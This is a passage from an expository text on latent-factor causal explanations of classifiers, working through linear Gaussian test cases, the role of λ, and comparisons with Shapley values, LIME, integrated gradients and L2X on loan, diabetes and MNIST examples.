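The measures discussed so far assign influence to factors that are already given. In the latent-factor method, the causal objective C also shapes the factors, because training chooses the generative map g that maximizes C + λD, where D is the data-fidelity term. With images, nobody knows in advance which factors training should find. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore also study two classifiers simple enough that the right factors can be worked out by hand and used to check the objective.

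### Points instead of pictures

In these test cases, an input X is a point with N coordinates, each an independent standard Gaussian. In the plane, where N is 2, the data form a round cloud centred on the origin. Statisticians call such a distribution isotropic, because it is the same in every direction. The generative map is linear:

X̂ = w_α α + w_β β + ε,

where X̂ is the generated point, α and β are independent standard Gaussian factors, and ε is Gaussian noise with variance γ in each coordinate. The vectors w_α and w_β are arrows in the plane. Raising α by 1 moves the generated point by w_α, whatever the value of β, so learning an explanation just means choosing the two arrows.

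The coloured shapes fit this setting if the horizontal coordinate represents colour, the vertical coordinate represents outline, and the two are uncorrelated. For a classifier that uses only colour, w_α should be horizontal and w_β vertical.

### One straight boundary

The simpler classifier has a single straight boundary through the origin, with p(Y = 1 | x) = σ(aᵀx). The vector a is perpendicular to the boundary, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The longer a is, the more sharply the output changes at the boundary.

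D is highest when the generated cloud matches the real one. Any two perpendicular arrows of the right length achieve this, because a round cloud looks the same after a rotation. D alone therefore cannot distinguish a factor for colour from one that mixes colour and outline.

C can. Suppose the boundary is perfectly sharp, there is no noise, and w_β stays perpendicular to w_α. If θ is the angle between w_α and a, then p(Y = 1 | α) = Φ(α / tan θ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. The value of C depends only on this angle:

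| Angle between w_α and a | C |
|---|---|
| 0° | 1 bit |
| 10° | 0.82 bits |
| 30° | 0.49 bits |
| 45° | 0.28 bits |
| 90° | 0 bits |

At 45°, p(Y = 1 | α) is Φ(α), which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average entropy is then 1/(2 ln 2), or about 0.72 bits, so C is about 0.28 bits. C falls quickly near the correct direction, where an error of ten degrees lowers it by 0.18 bits.

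The direction of w_β matters too. If w_α and w_β both pointed along a, the output would depend on the sign of α + β, and C would again be 0.28 bits. Although α would have exactly the right direction, β would still move points across the boundary.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues generalise this to N dimensions, with one causal factor and N − 1 noncausal factors, in their Proposition 3. They use Φ as the S-shaped function and give every arrow the length √(1 − γ), so that perpendicular arrows and noise together produce a variance of 1 in every direction. For any λ above zero, the objective reaches its maximum when w_α is parallel to a and the noncausal arrows are perpendicular to a and to one another.

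The proof starts from C = H(Y) − H(Y | α) and uses three lemmas. According to Lemma 7, H(Y) is always log 2 nats, or 1 bit, because the generated cloud is symmetric about the origin whatever the arrows are, so half of the outputs are 1. The arrows can therefore affect C only through H(Y | α), the uncertainty about Y that remains when α is known.

Lemma 8 finds the arrows that minimise this uncertainty. For a fixed value α = t, the quantity aᵀX̂ is Gaussian, and averaging Φ over a Gaussian gives Φ again:

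p(Y = 1 | α = t) = Φ( t · aᵀw_α / √(1 + ‖W_βᵀa‖² + γ‖a‖²) ),

where W_β contains all the noncausal arrows as columns. The uncertainty falls as this probability moves away from ½, so the fraction should be as far from zero as possible. The numerator is largest when w_α is parallel to a, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the denominator is smallest when every noncausal arrow is perpendicular to a. The same arrows are best for every value of t.

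Lemma 9 concerns D, the negative Kullback–Leibler divergence of the generated distribution from the data distribution. Apart from a constant, the divergence is half the sum of log ℓ + 1/ℓ over the variances ℓ of the generated cloud along its main axes. Each term is smallest when ℓ is 1, so D is highest when the cloud has variance 1 in every direction, as the data does. The arrows from Lemma 8 can also meet this condition, so C and D do not conflict and the value of λ makes no difference.

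The proposition depends on fixing the lengths of the arrows in advance. If w_α could grow, it would move points further from a soft boundary, to where the classifier is more certain, and C would rise. D would hardly fall at first, because it is flat near its maximum, so for any finite λ the best w_α would be somewhat too long. With a of length 1, no noise, and λ = 1, the variance along a would be about a third larger than in the data, and C would rise from 0.28 to 0.33 bits. w_α would still have the right direction, but the generated points would include too many extreme cases. An ordinary VAE decoder has no such limit on length.

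O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also calculated the objective numerically for many combinations of w_α and w_β, using a fairly steep boundary and, for each combination, 2,500 draws of α and 500 of β. C and its three variants were all largest when w_α pointed along a and w_β was perpendicular to a.

### Two conditions at once

Their other test case is an "and" classifier, which returns 1 with high probability only if a point lies on the positive side of two perpendicular boundaries:

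p(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a₁ᵀx) · σ(a₂ᵀx).

Suppose a bank approves applicants only if their income and their savings are both above average, and the two are uncorrelated among its applicants. Income is the horizontal coordinate and savings the vertical one, so the bank approves everyone in the upper right quarter of the plane. Both coordinates affect the decision, so the model has two causal factors, α₁ and α₂, and no noncausal ones.

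If the boundaries are sharp and there is no noise, the two factors determine the generated applicant and therefore the decision, so C equals H(Y). With two perpendicular arrows of unit length, which reproduce the data faithfully, a quarter of the generated applicants are approved and C is 0.811 bits, the same as for the classifier that required two coins to be heads.

Now let both arrows point along the diagonal, halfway between the income and savings axes. Every generated applicant lies on that line, with income and savings both above average or both below. Half of them get a loan, so C rises to 1 bit.

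The explanation is worse, however, because the model no longer generates applicants who are above average in one respect and below average in the other. These applicants make up half of the real ones and two thirds of the bank's refusals, and only they could show a user that the bank requires both conditions. A user who saw only applicants on the diagonal would conclude that the bank distinguishes rich applicants from poor ones.

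The whole gain in C comes from H(Y), because the model generates more approvals than the bank would give. This cannot happen with a single straight boundary through the origin, where H(Y) is always at its maximum (Lemma 7). But when one output is rare in the data, a generative map can raise C by producing that output more often. For the classifier that detects a watermark in one photograph in a hundred, C is 0.08 bits if the map is faithful and 1 bit if half of its pictures have watermarks.

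With sharp boundaries and no noise, any shared direction inside the upper right quarter gives 1 bit, not just the diagonal. Softer boundaries or noise make the diagonal the best choice, because it leads away from both boundaries equally fast.

In their simulations, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that C and both conditional variants were highest when the two arrows pointed in the same direction. The variant that averages the factors' separate influences did not follow this pattern. With sharp boundaries, it was 0.31 bits when the arrows lay along income and savings, but 0.28 bits when both lay on the diagonal.

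### How λ limits the distortion

D works against this collapse. Let ψ be the angle between two arrows of unit length that lie symmetrically on either side of the diagonal. The share of approvals is ½ − ψ/360°, which rises from a quarter to a half as the arrows close up. The divergence from the data, in nats, is

ln(sin ψ) + 1/sin²ψ − 1.

It is zero at ψ = 90° and grows without limit as ψ approaches zero, so any positive λ prevents a complete collapse. The table shows the best angle for several values of λ.

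| λ | Best angle between the arrows | Correlation between generated income and savings | Share approved | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.01 | 36° | 0.81 | 40% | 0.97 bits |
| 0.1 | 58° | 0.52 | 34% | 0.92 bits |
| 1 | 82° | 0.15 | 27% | 0.85 bits |
| Very large | 90° | 0 | 25% | 0.81 bits |

No finite λ reproduces the data exactly. Even with λ = 1, the model generates applicants whose income and savings are slightly correlated, although the two are uncorrelated in the data. With λ = 0.1, the false correlation is large enough to mislead a user about who applies to the bank.

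O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found the same pattern when they plotted the combined objective for a small and a large λ. As λ increased, the best directions moved away from the diagonal on opposite sides and became closer to perpendicular. They conclude that users must choose λ carefully, and their selection procedure is meant for making that choice.

The values in the table do not apply to images, because D is on a different scale for an image model. The effect of λ may also be much smaller for images. When Verhoeven and colleagues ran their own version of the selection procedure on the classifier of handwritten threes and eights, they got λ = 0.001 and nine noncausal factors, whereas the original paper used λ = 0.05 and seven. They report no significant difference in the explanations, although their λ was fifty times smaller.

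One likely reason is that threes and eights are about equally common in the data. H(Y) is then already close to its maximum, so changing how often the model generates each digit would raise C very little. A classifier for a rare disease would be a harder test, because C could rise a great deal if the model generated sick patients more often than they occur in the data.

### Which axes the factors follow

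A large λ makes the two arrows nearly perpendicular, but it does not determine which way they point. Suppose one arrow follows income and the other savings. Rotating both by 45° gives one factor for the applicant's overall financial means, which raises income and savings together, and another for the balance between them, which raises savings while lowering income. The distribution of generated applicants stays the same, so D does not change. The two new factors together give the same information as the two old ones, so C stays at 0.811 bits. Every other rotation also leaves D and C unchanged.

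The factors nevertheless describe the bank's decisions differently. Alone, income and savings each provide 0.31 bits of information about the decision, while overall means provides 0.45 bits and balance only 0.09. If a user lowers an approved applicant's income factor, the decision changes once, when income falls below average. Moving the balance factor far enough in either direction changes the approval to a refusal, because either income or savings eventually falls below average.

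Both descriptions are correct, since changing any of these factors can change the decision. But a user who receives the rotated pair would have to work out that the bank applies two separate conditions.

The objective therefore identifies the part of the space that matters to the classifier, but not the axes within it. If the bank's records had a third, irrelevant coordinate, a faithful map with two causal factors would get the highest C by using them for the plane of income and savings and leaving the third coordinate to β. Any two perpendicular axes in that plane would give the same C. In Proposition 3 the relevant part is a single line, so only the sign of α is undetermined, and raising α may make Y = 1 more or less likely. If there are at least two noncausal factors, they can rotate freely among themselves.

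This freedom comes from the prior, because independent standard Gaussian factors have the same joint distribution after any rotation. Averaging the separate influences of the causal factors would distinguish between the axes here, giving 0.31 bits for income and savings and 0.27 for overall means and balance. This supports O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' suggestion that separate influences might be easier to visualise, but only for a classifier whose conditions lie along perpendicular axes.

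### Whether the noncausal factors really have no influence

Reviewer 1 of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' paper objected that Proposition 3 shows only for Gaussian data that β has no effect on Y. The reviewer wrote that data for realistic classifiers are not Gaussian, so this is not guaranteed in general.

The conclusion is right, but Gaussian data are not enough for a guarantee either. Suppose the model of the bank has one causal and one noncausal factor. A faithful map does best when α follows overall financial means, which gives 0.45 bits, but β must then represent the balance between income and savings. β then determines the outcome in some cases and accounts for the remaining 0.36 bits. The data are Gaussian, as in Proposition 3, but the classifier depends on two directions and the model has only one causal factor.

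With other data, β may not be inert even when the boundary is a single straight line. Suppose the data are spread uniformly over a square with sides parallel to the axes, and each factor is drawn uniformly from an interval. A linear map can reproduce the square only by assigning one coordinate to each factor. If the boundary runs along a diagonal of the square, both coordinates affect the output equally, so α and β each provide 0.28 bits of information about the output.

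A more flexible map solves both problems, as it did for the classifier that accepts only red circles and blue squares. It could use α to set the probability that the classifier assigns to Y = 1, and β to choose among the inputs with that probability. For the square, α would set the distance from the boundary and β the position along it. The map would adjust the range of β so that the points still fill the square evenly.

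A rearrangement like this one works for any data, Gaussian or not, and any two-class classifier. If β influences the output under some map, rearranging that map leaves the distribution of generated inputs unchanged, so D stays the same if it depends only on that distribution. C rises, because α now contains everything about the input that matters to the classifier. The original map was therefore not the best one, so if the choice of map were unrestricted, β would have no influence at the optimum for any λ.

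In practice, a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent the rearranged map, and training may stop before finding it. The D of a VAE also depends on how well the encoder can infer the factors from an input, so a rearrangement that leaves the generated pictures unchanged can still lower D. Reviewer 1 is therefore right that there is no guarantee for a trained model. Users need to measure the influence of β after training, preferably while holding the other factors fixed.

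### From two dimensions to real classifiers

Reviewer 3 remarked that the theoretical results were almost immediate. That is fair for Proposition 3, since the direction perpendicular to a boundary is obviously the one that changes the output fastest. But an obvious answer is useful in a test case because a failure to find it would be easy to notice.

We can learn more about real classifiers from the problems in these cases than from the successes. If C favours a distorted picture of the data with only two coordinates and two conditions, there is no reason to expect a network with thousands of inputs to avoid this problem. The causal factors can also be rotated freely in any model with a standard Gaussian prior, unless some other part of its training prevents it.

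Proposition 3 is harder to extend. Real features are often correlated, unlike the coordinates of an isotropic cloud. A neural network's decision boundaries are also usually curved, so the direction that changes the output fastest differs from one input to another. A linear map has to use the same direction everywhere. The proof does not cover neural generative maps, which can use different directions for different inputs.

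The proposition also does not show that training finds the optimum. For their plots, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues calculated the objective at many combinations of angles and looked for the highest value. This is possible with two angles but not with the roughly 150,000 parameters of the decoder in their image experiments. There, gradient steps can end at a solution that is better only than its neighbours. Verhoeven and colleagues did not repeat the linear cases, but their success with the image classifiers is some evidence that training can find useful factors in small networks.

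Reviewer 3 also doubted that the method would scale to classifiers that depend on many factors, and the meta-reviewer for the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked for a discussion of this. The bank example shows one way it could fail. If applicants had to meet ten uncorrelated conditions instead of two, only one in 1,024 would get a loan. A faithful model would have a C of about 0.011 bits, while a model that moved all ten coordinates up and down together would still score 1 bit. The possible gain from distorting the data would be more than five times as large as with two conditions, and the causal term would barely reward representing the applicants correctly.

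## How latent-factor explanations differ from feature attribution

When features such as income and education vary together, anyone who changes one has to decide what happens to the other, and feature attribution involves the same decision. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues write that their factors have a causal relationship with the classifier, not a correlational one, and they compare their explanations with those of four attribution methods. Three of those methods also test how the classifier responds to altered inputs, so they don't measure only correlation.

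### What each method varies

LIME explains a classifier's decision on one input by approximating the classifier near that input. It divides a picture into superpixels, which are small patches of similar pixels, blanks out random selections of them, and runs the classifier on each altered picture. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches are visible, and uses the model's weights as the patches' scores.

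Calculating Shapley values requires filling in each feature that has not yet been revealed, usually with values from other inputs in the data. The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation is impractical for images. DeepSHAP approximates the Shapley values using the internal structure of a neural network.

Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. Along the way, it measures how fast the output changes with each pixel. The score of pixel i is

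(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt,

with t running from 0 to 1. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), and a pixel that the classifier ignores gets zero.

L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains one network to select a small part of each picture and another to predict the classifier's output from that part alone. The first network learns to select parts that make the output easy to predict, which approximately maximises the mutual information between the selected part and the output. The classifier runs only on complete pictures.

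| Method | What varies | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which patches of one input are visible | A score for each patch |
| Shapley values | Which features keep their values while the rest take other values | A score for each feature |
| Integrated gradients | All features at once, on a line from the baseline | A score for each feature |
| L2X | Which patches a second network can see | A selection of patches |
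| Latent factors | One factor, and every feature it controls | A row of generated inputs |

If a cause is anything that changes the output when someone sets it, LIME and integrated gradients are causal methods. Blanking out an image patch intervenes on the classifier's input, just as setting a latent factor α does. Whether Shapley values are causal depends on how the features left out are filled in.

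Only L2X clearly fits the description "correlational", although its objective is a mutual information, like the causal objective C. The difference is that training with C draws α from a random-number generator, whereas L2X takes its patches as they occur in the data. Suppose two binary features always agree and the classifier uses only the first. Both features are then equally informative, so L2X's objective doesn't favor the one the classifier uses. Changing one feature and running the classifier again would show which one it uses.

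However, latent factors would not show which of the two features matters to the classifier, because a generative map that is faithful to these data always changes both together when a user varies α.

### What happens to the features nobody has set

The bank's score is f = x₁, where x₁ is income. Income has a correlation of 0.8 with education, x₂. An applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1 has a score of 1, while the average score is 0. Two common methods divide this difference between the features.

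Conditional Shapley values fill in an unrevealed feature with the values it has among people who share the revealed features. Revealing education first therefore raises the expected score by 0.8, while revealing it after income adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, education gets 0.4 and income gets 0.6, which are also the causal Shapley values when education raises income.

Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal Shapley values, fill in an unrevealed feature with values from the whole population. Revealing education first therefore leaves the expected score at 0, so education gets 0 and income gets 1. Unlike causal Shapley values, both versions are the same for all three causal graphs because they depend only on the classifier and the distribution of the data.

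Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version. They start from the distinction, mentioned earlier, between a person's true features and the values that someone enters into the program. If T is the set of inputs that the tester fixes, the others keep their usual joint distribution, and the expected output is

E[Y | do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_rest)].

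Interventional Shapley values use this expectation. Conditional Shapley values fail a basic test because they can credit a feature that f does not depend on. In the example with two binary features that always agree, when both are 1, each feature gets a conditional value of ¼. The interventional values are ½ for the feature f depends on and 0 for the other.

This criticism led Janzing and colleagues to reject the definition behind SHAP, the software that popularised Shapley values in machine learning. SHAP's developers had defined the values with conditional expectations, but their program used interventional ones as an approximation because they were easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the approximation was right, and they warned other researchers against changing the software to fit the definition more closely.

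Their experiments add little to the argument. They used linear models and took the correct attribution of a feature to be its weight times its distance from the mean. Interventional Shapley values came much closer to this standard, both on simulated Gaussian data and on smartphone sensor readings. But for a linear model, that product is exactly the interventional Shapley value, so the standard favored the interventional version from the start. The experiments do show that the gap between the versions can be large on real data.

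Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that neither version is right in general. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by their Shapley values and replaced them one at a time with the population average. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This is unsurprising, since interventional values describe the effect of this kind of replacement, but the test is also the relevant one for an applicant who wants to know what the bank's program responds to.

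Their second example has the opposite result. Using gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Ranking the genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40, because those values also give credit to genes that the model dropped. A biologist looking for genes to test cares little which gene from a group the model kept.

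Crediting an unused feature can also help an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a conditional value because it correlates with some of the inputs. They suggest using such values to detect models that rely on a forbidden feature through its correlates. The value alone does not show whether the model exploits the correlation or uses the correlated features because they are relevant for other reasons.

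Researchers have not settled on one version of Shapley values. In February 2026, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) described the interventional version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) described the conditional one as standard. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) mainly uses conditional values. It notes that interventional values always give an unused feature zero credit but rely on impossible combinations of features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends the interventional version for debugging and the conditional one for measuring how well a feature predicts the output in the observed data. This division seems right, and it means that "feature attribution" is too broad a term to contrast with causal explanation.

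### Which way the causal factor points

The latent-factor method also has to determine how education changes when income does. For a linear classifier, the answer follows from the training objective.

Suppose the data are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The classifier has weights a, and its output is 1 whenever the score aᵀx is positive. The generative map is linear and has no noise, with one causal factor and enough noncausal factors to fill the remaining dimensions:

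X = w_α α + W_β β.

C reaches its maximum of 1 bit when α alone determines the sign of the score. The noncausal factors must then leave the score unchanged, so W_βᵀa = 0. The data-fidelity term D is highest when the generated data have the same covariance as the real data:

w_α w_αᵀ + W_β W_βᵀ = Σ.

Multiplying both sides by a removes the second term and leaves w_α (w_αᵀa) = Σa, so w_α points along Σa. Multiplying by aᵀ as well shows that w_αᵀa is the square root of aᵀΣa, which gives the length:

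w_α = Σa / √(aᵀΣa).

The sign is arbitrary. This arrow maximizes both terms, so any positive λ gives the same result. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, Σa equals a, which matches O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' Proposition 3. A softer boundary would make the arrow somewhat too long, as it does for uncorrelated data, but would not change its direction.

For the bank, a is (1, 0) and Σa is (1, 0.8). Raising α by 1 therefore raises income by 1 and education by 0.8, although the classifier ignores education. The noncausal arrow, (0, 0.6), changes only education. The table compares these changes with the attributions for the applicant at (1, 1).

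| Explanation | Income | Education |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the average applicant | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Change in each feature when α rises by 1 | 1 | 0.8 |

The first three rows divide up a score of 1, while the last describes a movement, so the numbers are not on the same scale. They still show which features appear in the explanation. In a sweep, the applicant reaches the boundary at an income of 0 and an education of 0.2. A user might conclude that the applicant would be refused only after losing both, when losing the income would be enough.

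The formula for the factor contains only Σ and a, so all three causal graphs for income and education, which produce the same Σ, also produce the same factor. If income pays for education, the sweep shows what would happen to an applicant whose income changed. If education raises income, or parents' wealth affects both, changing an applicant's income would not change their education, so the sweep would not show what would happen to them.

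### The same direction in brain imaging

Each entry of Σa is the covariance between one feature and the classifier's score. Neuroscientists already use this vector, which they call the "activation pattern", to interpret linear models of brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* because a model's weights can be misleading about which measurements carry the signal of interest. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies the same formula to classifiers of brain-scan data.

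In the linear case, the explanation that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues call causal looks the same as a map of covariances. Setting α changes the score, so α does affect the output. But the user sees the feature changes that accompany a change of score in the data. In this respect, the method resembles conditional Shapley values more than interventional ones.

The resemblance to activation patterns also implies that α can leave a feature still although the classifier uses it. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test. The blood glucose reading is

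G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate eaten, in grams, and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes. A reading of 125 could come from diabetes or from 100 grams of carbohydrate, so a good classifier corrects for breakfast by using the score G − 0.4·C. Its weight on carbohydrate is negative although breakfast has no connection with having diabetes. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it helps to remove noise from another feature.

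The score depends on diabetes and random noise but not on carbohydrate intake C, so its covariance with C is zero. A faithful generative map would therefore let α change the glucose reading but not the carbohydrate eaten at breakfast. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the corresponding result for activation patterns and treats it as an advantage. It is useful to a doctor who wants to know how diabetic patients differ from others, but it doesn't show a developer that the classifier's answer will be wrong if a patient misreports breakfast.

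Attribution methods that describe the classifier correctly can still mislead readers about the disease. The interventional Shapley value of carbohydrate is −10 for a patient who ate 25 grams more than average. This is the correct contribution to the classifier's score, but someone could take it to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that LIME has the same problem, since its explanations are the weights of a linear model.

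Conditional Shapley values for the disease itself are also negative for carbohydrate, because among people with the same glucose reading, those who ate more carbohydrate at breakfast are less likely to have diabetes. Martin and Haufe remove this effect by treating a feature's context as set by intervention instead of observed. When the glucose reading is set this way, it no longer connects breakfast with diabetes, and carbohydrate gets a value of zero. The calculation requires the causal graph, and it explains the disease rather than the classifier's output, so it doesn't show that the classifier uses breakfast.

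### What the noncausal factors reveal

A user of the latent-factor method can recover the missing information from β. In the linear case, the noncausal arrows are perpendicular to the classifier's weights, so they cover exactly the changes that leave the score the same. For the diabetes classifier, a change in β that adds 25 grams of carbohydrate also adds 10 to the glucose reading but doesn't change the score. The user can infer that the classifier corrects for breakfast, because the higher reading alone would have raised the score.

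The bank example shows that α may reveal little by comparison. A classifier that uses only income and one that uses only education have weights 90 degrees apart, but their causal factors, which point along (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), are less than 13 degrees apart. If the inputs were pictures instead of two numbers, the two sweeps would be hard to tell apart. The noncausal factors, however, differ completely, since β changes only education for the first classifier and only income for the second.

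The sweeps of the noncausal factors, β, are worth examining as carefully as those of the causal factors, α, although the method presents α as the explanation. This works best when there are few noncausal factors, because with hundreds a user would have to work out what many changes with little effect on the classifier have in common.

### The comparison on handwritten digits

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues compared their method with LIME, DeepSHAP, integrated gradients and L2X on the classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s, using the first picture of a 3 and the first picture of an 8 in the validation set. LIME used 10,000 altered samples and up to ten superpixels. DeepSHAP used 1,000 random training pictures for comparison, integrated gradients started from a black image, and L2X selected four patches of 4 by 4 pixels.

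All four methods produce saliency maps, which mark the pixels or patches that matter to the output, while the latent-factor method produces rows of digits. Changing the causal factor α opens or closes the loops that distinguish an eight from a three. Changing the noncausal factor, shown alongside, rotates the digit without changing its classification. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue that a saliency map cannot separate these two changes because they involve the same pixels. A pixel in the gap of a three may turn white because the loop closes or because the digit rotates, but a map gives that pixel only one score.

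Saliency maps do have this limitation, but the choice of baseline makes integrated gradients look worse than necessary. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero. This includes the gaps on the left side of a three, which matter most for distinguishing it from an eight because filling them would turn it into one. A different baseline could give these pixels nonzero scores. DeepSHAP avoids the problem because some of its comparison pictures have white pixels there.

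Two reviewers of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues doubted that the comparison was meaningful. Reviewer 2 wrote that it was "not really a comparison" because the explanations were in different formats, and would have preferred a comparison with other generative models that learn separate factors. Reviewer 3 found it strange to compare saliency maps with generated samples. This reviewer wrote that samples work well in simple cases but are unlikely to help in complex ones, where the user does not already know which differences to look for.

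The first complaint is justified because the comparison has no common score and no test with users. It illustrates what a sweep can show that a map cannot, but it doesn't establish that sweeps help people understand the classifier better. Researchers could compare the two formats fairly by giving one group saliency maps and another group sweeps, then asking both to predict the classifier's output on new or altered pictures. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues themselves call for more research on how users understand explanations.

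Reviewer 3's second point is harder to answer with an experiment on threes and eights, because everyone knows how these digits differ. A user who sees loops closing recognises the difference immediately. In a medical scan, several subtle changes might occur together as α varies, and a user without medical knowledge might notice the wrong one.

### Implausible inputs or features that move together

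Changing one feature at a time tends to produce inputs that do not occur in the data. Among applicants with an income of 1, only about one in 740 has an education below −1. The interventional calculation combines that income with education levels from the whole population, so nearly one in six of its artificial applicants has an education that low. This is harmless for f = x₁, where education has no effect. But a neural network may behave unpredictably on combinations that were rare in its training data, and its Shapley values would include that behaviour. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that using such inputs can inflate the apparent importance of correlated features. LIME's images with blanked-out patches and the nearly black images in integrated gradients are also unusual inputs.

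Latent factors avoid most inputs outside the data if the generative map is faithful, but they move correlated features together. These two problems are linked. The only way to find out whether a classifier uses income or education is to change one without the other. The more strongly the two are correlated, the fewer applicants have the resulting combination, and at a correlation of 1, every informative test uses an input outside the data.

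Which drawback matters more depends on what the user wants to know. Someone checking a public application form should care about implausible entries, because applicants may submit them. A doctor whose patients all come from the same population has less reason to care how the classifier treats anatomically impossible scans.

A user can also combine the two approaches by sweeping α to find a realistic pair of inputs with different outputs, then using feature attribution to explain the difference in output. For the bank, integrated gradients from (0, 0.2) to (1, 1) gives income a score of 1 and education a score of 0, although both features differ. With images, this would show which of the pixels changed by the sweep affect the classifier. Integrated gradients still uses blends of the two pictures along the straight line between them, so the combination reduces the problem of implausible inputs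 but does not remove it.

Reviewer 1 also objected that the latent-factor method needs training data, which may be confidential, whereas feature-selection methods need only the model. This is true of LIME and of integrated gradients with a black baseline, but not of feature attribution in general. In the digit comparison, DeepSHAP used 1,000 training pictures and L2X used nearly 10,000.

### Factors without names

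O'Shaughnessy and colleagues claimed that latent factors form a more expressive vocabulary than feature selection or saliency maps. Reviewer 1 also thought this went too far, objecting that α is "un-nameable" and coarse-grained, so users would still find it hard to explain the classifier's decision.

The bank example supports the objection. α equals the applicant's income exactly, so its correct name is "income". But a user who sees a row of applicants becoming richer and better educated might reasonably call the factor "social class". The user would then believe that the bank takes education into account. An attribution method starts with named features and gives education a score of 0 or 0.4, so the user at least knows which feature the score refers to.

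Latent factors may be more expressive than individual features, since one factor can represent a pattern across hundreds of pixels, such as a closing loop, for which no single feature exists. But a flexible factor may be harder to name because it can combine several aspects of the data. With more than one causal factor, there may also be several equally good sets to name.

Feature names help a lot when each feature already means something, as on a loan form. They help much less with images, where a pixel's "name" is only its position. Someone who reads a saliency map still has to interpret it, by recognising that the highlighted pixels belong to the gap in a three. Goyal and colleagues avoid this step by starting from concepts that people have labelled, but their method can only measure the influence of those concepts. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' method can find an aspect that nobody anticipated,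 but they acknowledge that better ways to communicate what each factor controls would improve their explanations.

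## What image classifiers show, and whether the learned factors are well defined

Someone has to look at the pictures a latent factor produces before they can name it, so image experiments are a harder test of such factors than a loan form with two entries. In 2020, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues ran theirs on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes). Both consist of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images, so each input is a list of 784 numbers.

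### Digits and clothes

They trained a small neural network to distinguish threes from eights, and it labelled 99.6% of the test pictures correctly. Their explanation of it has one causal factor α and seven noncausal factors β. Changing α turns threes into eights and back while the thickness and slant of the stroke stay the same. Changing a noncausal factor alters style, such as thickness and slant, but not the classifier's output.

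The classifier's output differs from the true class for only 0.4% of the test digits, so a generative model trained with the true labels instead of the classifier would probably have found much the same causal factor. The experiment shows that the method can separate a digit's identity from its style, but not whether it would expose a classifier that relied on something else, such as a mark in the corner of the picture.

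For a classifier of ones, fours and nines, which was also 99.6% accurate, they used two causal and two noncausal factors. They swept one causal factor in very small steps around the points where the label changes. The small steps show which part of the stroke is changing when the label does. In one row, the left branch of a four gradually closes into the loop of a nine while the stem stays in place.

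A classifier of the same design reached 95.2% accuracy on pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats, which are harder to tell apart at this size. Its explanation has two causal and four noncausal factors. The information flow to the output was large for the causal factors and small for the noncausal ones. Replacing a causal factor of each encoded picture with a random draw lowered accuracy considerably, while replacing a noncausal factor hardly changed it.

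The fall in accuracy has to be measured from the classifier's accuracy on pictures that the VAE has reconstructed with no factor changed. Encoding and decoding a picture loses some detail, which can itself lower accuracy. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues therefore report this baseline too.

### A larger flow but a smaller loss of accuracy

The two tests agree on which factors matter, but they rank the two causal factors differently. Replacing α₂ reduced accuracy less than replacing α₁, even though α₂ had the higher information flow. Reviewer 2 of the paper by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked why, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

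An obvious guess is that the factors interact, since only the replacement test leaves the other factors unchanged. But this cannot explain the reversal by itself, because

I(α₁;Y) + I(α₂;Y | α₁) = I(α₂;Y) + I(α₁;Y | α₂).

Both sides equal the information that the two factors provide together. So if α₂ has the larger flow on its own, it also has the larger flow when the other causal factor is held fixed, by the same margin.

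A more likely explanation is that accuracy depends only on the most probable class, while information flow depends on all the probabilities. Suppose one factor has two equally likely settings, and "coat" is the only alternative to "dress". If the settings give "dress" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the factor's information flow is 0.17 bits, but replacing the factor never changes the label because "dress" is always the most probable class. If the two settings of another factor give "dress" probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, its information flow is 0.007 bits, but a random replacement changes the label half the time.

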